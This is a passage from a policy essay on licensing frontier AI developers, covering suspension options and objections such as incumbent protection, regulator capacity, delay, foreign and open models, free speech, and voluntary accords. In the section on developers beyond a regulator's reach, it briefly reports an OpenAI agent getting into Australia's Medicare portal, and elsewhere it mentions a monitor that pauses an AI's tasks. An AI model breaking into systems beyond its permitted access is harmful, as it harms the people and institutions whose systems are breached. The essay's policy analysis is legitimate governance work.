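Clause 10 gives the regulator several options short of shutting down a model already in public use. The regulator could disable one ability, stop the model from acting without a person's approval, or order the company to return to an earlier model. If, for example, a complete shutdown would cost customers 100 a day and a return to the earlier model would cost them 5, the regulator could keep the milder measure in force for 20 times as long at the same total cost.

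Customers that have automated the most work would suffer most from even a brief interruption and so have the greatest need of a fallback, as OpenAI's monitoring of Astra shows. When the monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the company may ask the user to review the action before the work continues, but when a business has connected the model directly to its own software, the task stops. The licence should require the developer to rehearse switching to an earlier model, as nuclear sites rehearse emergencies, and to tell customers in advance which functions they would lose.

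An earlier model is a good fallback only if it does not have the same fault. If several generations share it, the regulator may have to let essential users, such as hospitals, continue under closer monitoring while it cuts off everyone else.

Security conditions must stay in force during a suspension, because the model's weights remain on the company's servers and a thief can still copy them. If the company has already published the weights, suspending its licence does not stop other people from running the model.

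## What are the strongest objections to licensing AI developers?

The specimen licence needs a regulator that understands frontier models, makes decisions within months and has authority over every developer that matters. Many critics doubt that such a regulator can exist, and others think licensing would do harm even with one. Some of these objections apply to any licence, while others apply only to particular designs, such as a permit for public release.

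### Protection for incumbents

Large companies can usually afford regulation better than their challengers can. In the Stanford University essay *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues argue that licensing could give a few of them control of the most advanced AI. They cite one study that put the median cost of bringing a new drug to market at $985 million, and another that found that makers of new medical devices faced meaningful competition only from established firms. Established companies and professions sometimes support licensing that would make it harder for others to compete. American states where physicians' groups lobby more are more likely to license healthcare occupations, and Microsoft has called for licences for large AI models and the data centres that host them.

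Compliance costs that don't vary with company size hurt small companies most. Suppose a licence costs its holder $20 million a year in staff, tests and paperwork. That is 0.04% of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion a year, and 20% for one that takes in $100 million.

An exemption for small companies removes this burden but gives companies just below the threshold a reason to stay there. If the threshold is $500 million in revenue, crossing it costs a company $20 million. The exemption may also cover small companies whose systems are hazardous. Guha and colleagues criticise a 2023 Senate bill that would have licensed only companies with many users, noting that OpenAI was fairly obscure until it released ChatGPT.

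Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) also want the law to cover large developers rather than particular models or uses, in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*. Spending on training is a better measure of size than revenue or users, because it follows the hazard more closely and a company that can pay for a frontier model can probably pay for a licence. *Certified Safe* puts the largest investment in training a model at $600,000 in 2017 and over $100 million by 2024, and projects $1 billion by 2027. A $20 million licence would add 20% to the cost of a $100 million training run but only 2% to a $1 billion one. At that price, the cost of chips would keep out far more challengers than the licence would.

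Delay hurts a newcomer more than fees do. An established developer can sell its existing model while it waits for consent, but a newcomer may have nothing to sell. Lawfare warns that the public misses out on new tools when new firms have no clear route to the frontier. Any licence favours incumbents to some extent, but flat fees and open-ended reviews make this much worse. A regulator could instead give first-time applicants a firm deadline and charge its levy in proportion to revenue.

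### Ignorance and capture

*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) argues that the FDA's method of approving drugs depends on conditions that frontier AI mostly lacks. Daniel Carpenter is a Harvard scholar who wrote a history of the FDA.

| What approval depends on | Drugs | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed thing to approve | A molecule | A model that developers and customers keep changing |
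| Known harms | Liver damage and other effects that doctors have measured for decades | Harms that nobody may have imagined yet |
| Tests that the regulator can see | Clinical trials of a drug the FDA already knows about | Tests inside the company, which may not document them |
| Activity that is hard to hide | Insurers and prescribers make secret sales difficult | Large training runs are visible, but later changes to a model may not be |

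The objection in the second row is the most serious, because testers look for failures that someone has already thought of. Financial regulators ran stress tests before the 2008 crisis, but did not test for a severe enough fall in house prices. Guha and colleagues add that a crash test works because it imitates a real crash, whereas a general-purpose model has no single use for a test to imitate.

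Regulators may also lack the staff to enforce their decisions. American agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, and nobody supervises AI developers on a similar scale. Even the FDA struggles to follow up after approving a drug. Companies had promised 85 further studies of drugs approved in 2008, but five years later they had completed only 26.

Licensing the company avoids part of this problem, because the company remains identifiable however often it changes its models. The FDA has also begun to let makers of AI medical devices describe future updates in advance, so that one approval covers them all. An AI licence could set limits for updates in the same way. With either method, the regulator still wouldn't know which harms to look for, so this objection applies to any licence, though most strongly to one that treats a model as a finished product.

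Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility of an approval system for AI. American drug law began in 1906 by letting regulators act only after a product was on sale. It added review before sale in the 1930s and required proof of effectiveness from 1962, as pharmacology and statistics improved. Lighter rules for AI might likewise teach regulators enough to run a stricter system later. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) favour avoiding overregulation in the short term while governments build the capacity to regulate well if needed. Schuett and colleagues also want governments to build capacity urgently, but alongside binding principles.

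Building capacity first is difficult because a regulator learns partly by having the power to refuse. Carpenter and Ezell explain that companies follow a drug regulator's testing standards because they need its approval, and that a firm with new products on the way has reason to keep the regulator's good opinion. They also warn that the worst AI risks might materialise before gradual learning has finished. A licence with only a few hold points would let a regulator start learning before it knows how to judge every model.

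Expertise does not protect a regulator from political pressure. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, expects an AI licensing agency to punish companies that the government dislikes. Its recent example did not involve a licence. When Anthropic decided to widen access to its Fable and Mythos models in 2026, the White House used export controls to bar foreign nationals from them, even those living in the United States. Anthropic could not apply the rule customer by customer, so it shut the models down. Fable stayed unavailable for weeks while the company negotiated in private.

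Cato opposes licensing, but it calls this arrangement "a licensing system in disguise" and considers it worse than a formal one, which would at least require published reasons and allow appeals. A government that wants to punish an AI company can already do so, and a law that sets out the grounds for refusing a licence could limit its discretion. The risk of such punishment is greatest in designs that give the decision to politicians, such as Jayapal's plan for Congress to grant the largest companies' charters.

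### Delay

The Center for Data Innovation's *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* (2026) recommends giving CAISI more money to test models in partnership with their developers, instead of a general approval requirement. The Washington Examiner's *Trump should keep AI free from bureaucratic control* (2026) compares pre-approval to the FDA, which it blames for holding back promising medicines. Harm from delay is easy to overlook, because a patient who dies waiting for a good drug is not counted among its side effects. A regulator may therefore worry too much about approving something dangerous and too little about blocking something useful.

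Regulators can partly choose how long reviews take. Guha and colleagues report that the FDA's median review took 2.8 years between 1986 and 1992, while the median for standard applications in 2018 was 10.1 months. But researchers found that the agency may have saved time by accepting less evidence. According to Carpenter and Ezell, the main burden of this kind of regulation is the experiments a company must run before the agency decides, so faster decisions would remove only a small part of it. A careful company would run some of those experiments anyway, so licensing adds only the ones it would otherwise have skipped.

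Critics of licensing often point to nuclear power, where delay is expensive. A company that has borrowed $10 billion at 7% pays about $700 million in interest for each year of delay, whether the cause is a slow regulator or a badly made part. The size of a cost overrun therefore does not show how much of it licensing caused.

In several British and American cases, the regulator was only one cause of the delay or shutdown. Problems over land held up the licences for both Tradebe Inutec and Sizewell C, and a quicker safety review would not have resolved them. The idle reactors at Hunterston and Davis-Besse were damaged, and a prudent owner would have kept them shut even without a regulator.

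Unclear or disproportionate licensing requirements did cause some avoidable delay, as Tradebe Inutec's uncertainty about ONR's expectations and the British taskforce's complaints about excessive process suggest. These cases do not show that licensing was to blame for every late reactor. Its total effect cannot be measured directly, because no government lets companies run unlicensed power reactors. Common Dreams, which supports licensing for AI, asserts that licensing made the nuclear industry safer and did not destroy it. It offers no evidence on cost, and an industry can survive while building much less than it otherwise would.

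How much a review slows AI development depends both on how long it takes and on whether the developer can keep working in the meantime. Suppose a developer produces a new generation of models every six months and the regulator takes three months to decide. If the developer has to wait for each decision before starting the next generation, each generation takes nine months, and the developer completes four in three years instead of six. If it can work during the review, each model arrives three months late but the pace stays the same. A regulator that requires consent for training runs should therefore let developers apply well before they are ready to start.

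Some slowing may also be desirable. Dario Amodei, whose company would need a licence, wrote in September 2026 that "we must slow the pace" at which developers improve their models' capabilities.

In an article on the website of Encode, an AI policy group, Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology argues that a permit covering only public release would leave the risks of internal use in place. It would also delay outside experts' examination of the models, she says. Her objection is weak against a licence that also covers training and internal use and lets outside evaluators examine the models. Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, had already proposed licensing throughout a model's life.

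### Developers and models beyond the regulator's reach

In *Regulating AI Development*, a paper for the Hoover Institution, Koonin (2026) argues that regulating the use of AI within a country is broadly feasible, but that the structure of AI development at the global frontier weakens the usual methods of controlling it. Liccardo (2026), a member of Congress, warned in *AI doesn't need a regulator. It needs a referee* that excessive regulation would give China the lead.

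Developers cannot easily escape a condition on market access by moving their laboratories, because they must still meet it to sell their models in the country that set it. If compliance costs $50 million a year, a developer might abandon a market that earns it $20 million a year, but not one that earns it $2 billion. The United States or the European Union could therefore impose conditions that Malaysia or Australia might struggle to impose alone.

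Countries do not always compete to have the weakest rules. Europe long regulated drugs less strictly than the United States did, but Carpenter and Ezell report that it moved towards the American approach and that many observers now consider its rules stricter. However, governments may be less willing to follow each other in regulating AI, because frontier AI developers matter more to national power than drug companies do.

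Controls on training don't reach as far, because a national regulator can inspect only the data centres on its own territory. But large training runs are difficult to hide from the companies that supply the computing power. Common Dreams points out that the most advanced chips come from a handful of factories, and proposes an international agreement with inspections, like the ones governments have negotiated for nuclear weapons. According to Guha and colleagues, governments have already found hardware easier to control than software, though companies may redesign their products to avoid the controls.

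Neither kind of condition fully protects a country from a model trained abroad. The OpenAI agent that got into Australia's Medicare portal was not on sale to Australians, so a condition on sales would not have stopped it. Once a foreign developer publishes a model's weights, people can download them outside any market that a regulator supervises.

Guha and colleagues doubt that licensing can keep up with open models. Many designs are public, training software is free, and small models sometimes match larger ones, so the number of models that need a licence could grow beyond what an agency can handle. They also question how much danger models add. In one exercise, students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used chatbots to identify possible pandemic viruses and ways to make them. Guha and colleagues found substantially similar pointers on Wikipedia, and suggest that controls on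 laboratories and materials might do more good.

That was a reasonable challenge to the 2023 evidence, which concerned what a chatbot could tell someone. It is less persuasive for agents that can break into computer systems, which an encyclopedia cannot do. The controls on laboratories would be worth having in any case. Open release remains a serious gap in every national licence, and the gap grows if foreign developers that publish their weights approach the frontier.

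### The First Amendment

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects freedom of speech and generally forbids prior restraint, in which the government requires permission before someone can publish. A pre-approval system could be unconstitutional if models count partly as speech, according to the article on Encode's website. The Cato Institute worries that even voluntary standards, combined with eager auditors, could lead developers to narrow the range of lawful speech their models produce.

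Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, expect a well-drafted licensing law to survive a free-speech challenge. In *Bernstein*, a case about a licence requirement for encryption software, a federal district court treated the author's program as speech. On appeal, the court distinguished code that people read from code that only instructs a machine. Mark and Scher think a model's weights resemble the second kind, because nobody uses trillions of numbers to express an idea to another person. Training algorithms are more likely to be protected, since engineers write, read and discuss them, and so is text that a person produces with a model's help. But *Bernstein* is not binding precedent, and the Supreme Court has not ruled on whether software or AI outputs are speech.

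If a court did treat a model as speech, the legal test would depend on whether the rule concerned the model's content. A rule that ignores content must be substantially related to an important government interest. One that targets particular content faces a much harder test, because it must be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. A check on whether a model seeks power might count as a rule about conduct, but a check on whether it writes instructions for a biological weapon looks more like a rule about content.

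The government could still win under the harder test. In 2010 the Supreme Court upheld a ban on helping designated terrorist groups, even though the help was training in peaceful conflict resolution and the government had not shown an attack was imminent. Mark and Scher think a similar argument could work for models that help people make biological weapons. They concede that some judges may find the danger of losing control of AI too abstract.

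A licensing system for speech normally also needs clear standards, prompt decisions and access to the courts, and the government has to justify any refusal. That burden of justification conflicts with the main advantage of an AI licence, which is that doubt counts against the applicant. If a court imposed it, a regulator with inconclusive test results might have to allow a release. Congress could reduce this risk by placing the strictest hold points on training, security and internal use, which look less like speech than publication does.

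Mark and Scher favour restricting dangerous models, so they are not neutral, and their view of how courts would rule is a prediction. They also expect problems under administrative law, because an agency would need a new statute from Congress before it could license models, and its rulemaking might be too slow for AI. The free-speech objection is specific to the United States, and it is much stronger against a ban on publishing weights or research than against a duty to monitor agents inside a company.

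### A voluntary accord or a halt

The Cato Institute considers the White House accord of September 2026 better than licensing. Under the accord, each company can choose its own external auditor, and the government does not have to license auditors. Cato argues that an audit can find flaws before they cause harm, while companies stay free to change their methods as the technology changes. Because the companies' promises under the accord are public, the Federal Trade Commission might be able to punish a company that breaks them. An audit record could also help a court distinguish recklessness from an honest mistake.

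Cato admits that the accord does not bind new developers that never signed it, define "robust" controls, or limit what the government can do to enforce them. But Cato is too confident about the auditors, because an AI auditor chosen and paid by its client has the same reason to keep quiet as Gujarat's old auditors had. If auditors kept quiet, the Commission would have little to enforce.

Other critics think even a strict licence permits too much. In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, published an article in *Time* whose title included the words "We Need to Shut it All Down". Someone who takes this position can object that a licence legitimises work that ought to stop. Investors and customers can see from the licence that the activity is lawful and likely to continue, and the more they commit to it, the harder it becomes to end. Lynas's licences followed this pattern,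 lengthening from a temporary two years to the present ten.

AI developers are already making commitments of this kind without a licence. Common Dreams cites reports that Anthropic has committed at least $518 billion to computing over the coming decade, about 80% of it under contracts it cannot cancel. A planned sale of shares would also give many American households a financial interest in the company's growth. Refusing to license developers would not undo any of this, but a licence could give a regulator the power to pause training or deployment. Common Dreams proposes that this power override any computing contract.

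Licensing can also halt development, because a regulator can refuse every application if it finds no safety case good enough. Mark and Scher think courts would accept a licensing process more readily than a moratorium. But this works only if the regulator is willing to refuse, and the pressure to approve grows as a developer spends more. A law could make refusal easier by treating an application as refused if the regulator doesn't respond.

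Whether a halt is justified depends mainly on the size and likelihood of the harm. If the possible harm has no upper limit, the calculation that favours a conditional licence over a refusal no longer works. Carpenter and Ezell reply that imagining the end of the world does not by itself justify the most restrictive response. Guha and colleagues describe a similar alarm in 2010, when scientists created a synthetic genome and people feared that amateurs would make new diseases. This had not happened by the time Guha and colleagues wrote, but one false alarm is weak evidence that fears about AI are also mistaken, particularly when the developers themselves warn of catastrophe.

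A government could ban training above some level of capability and license the work below it, as the Sanders-Casar bill attempts to do. The regulator would then have to predict, before a training run began, whether the finished model would exceed that level.
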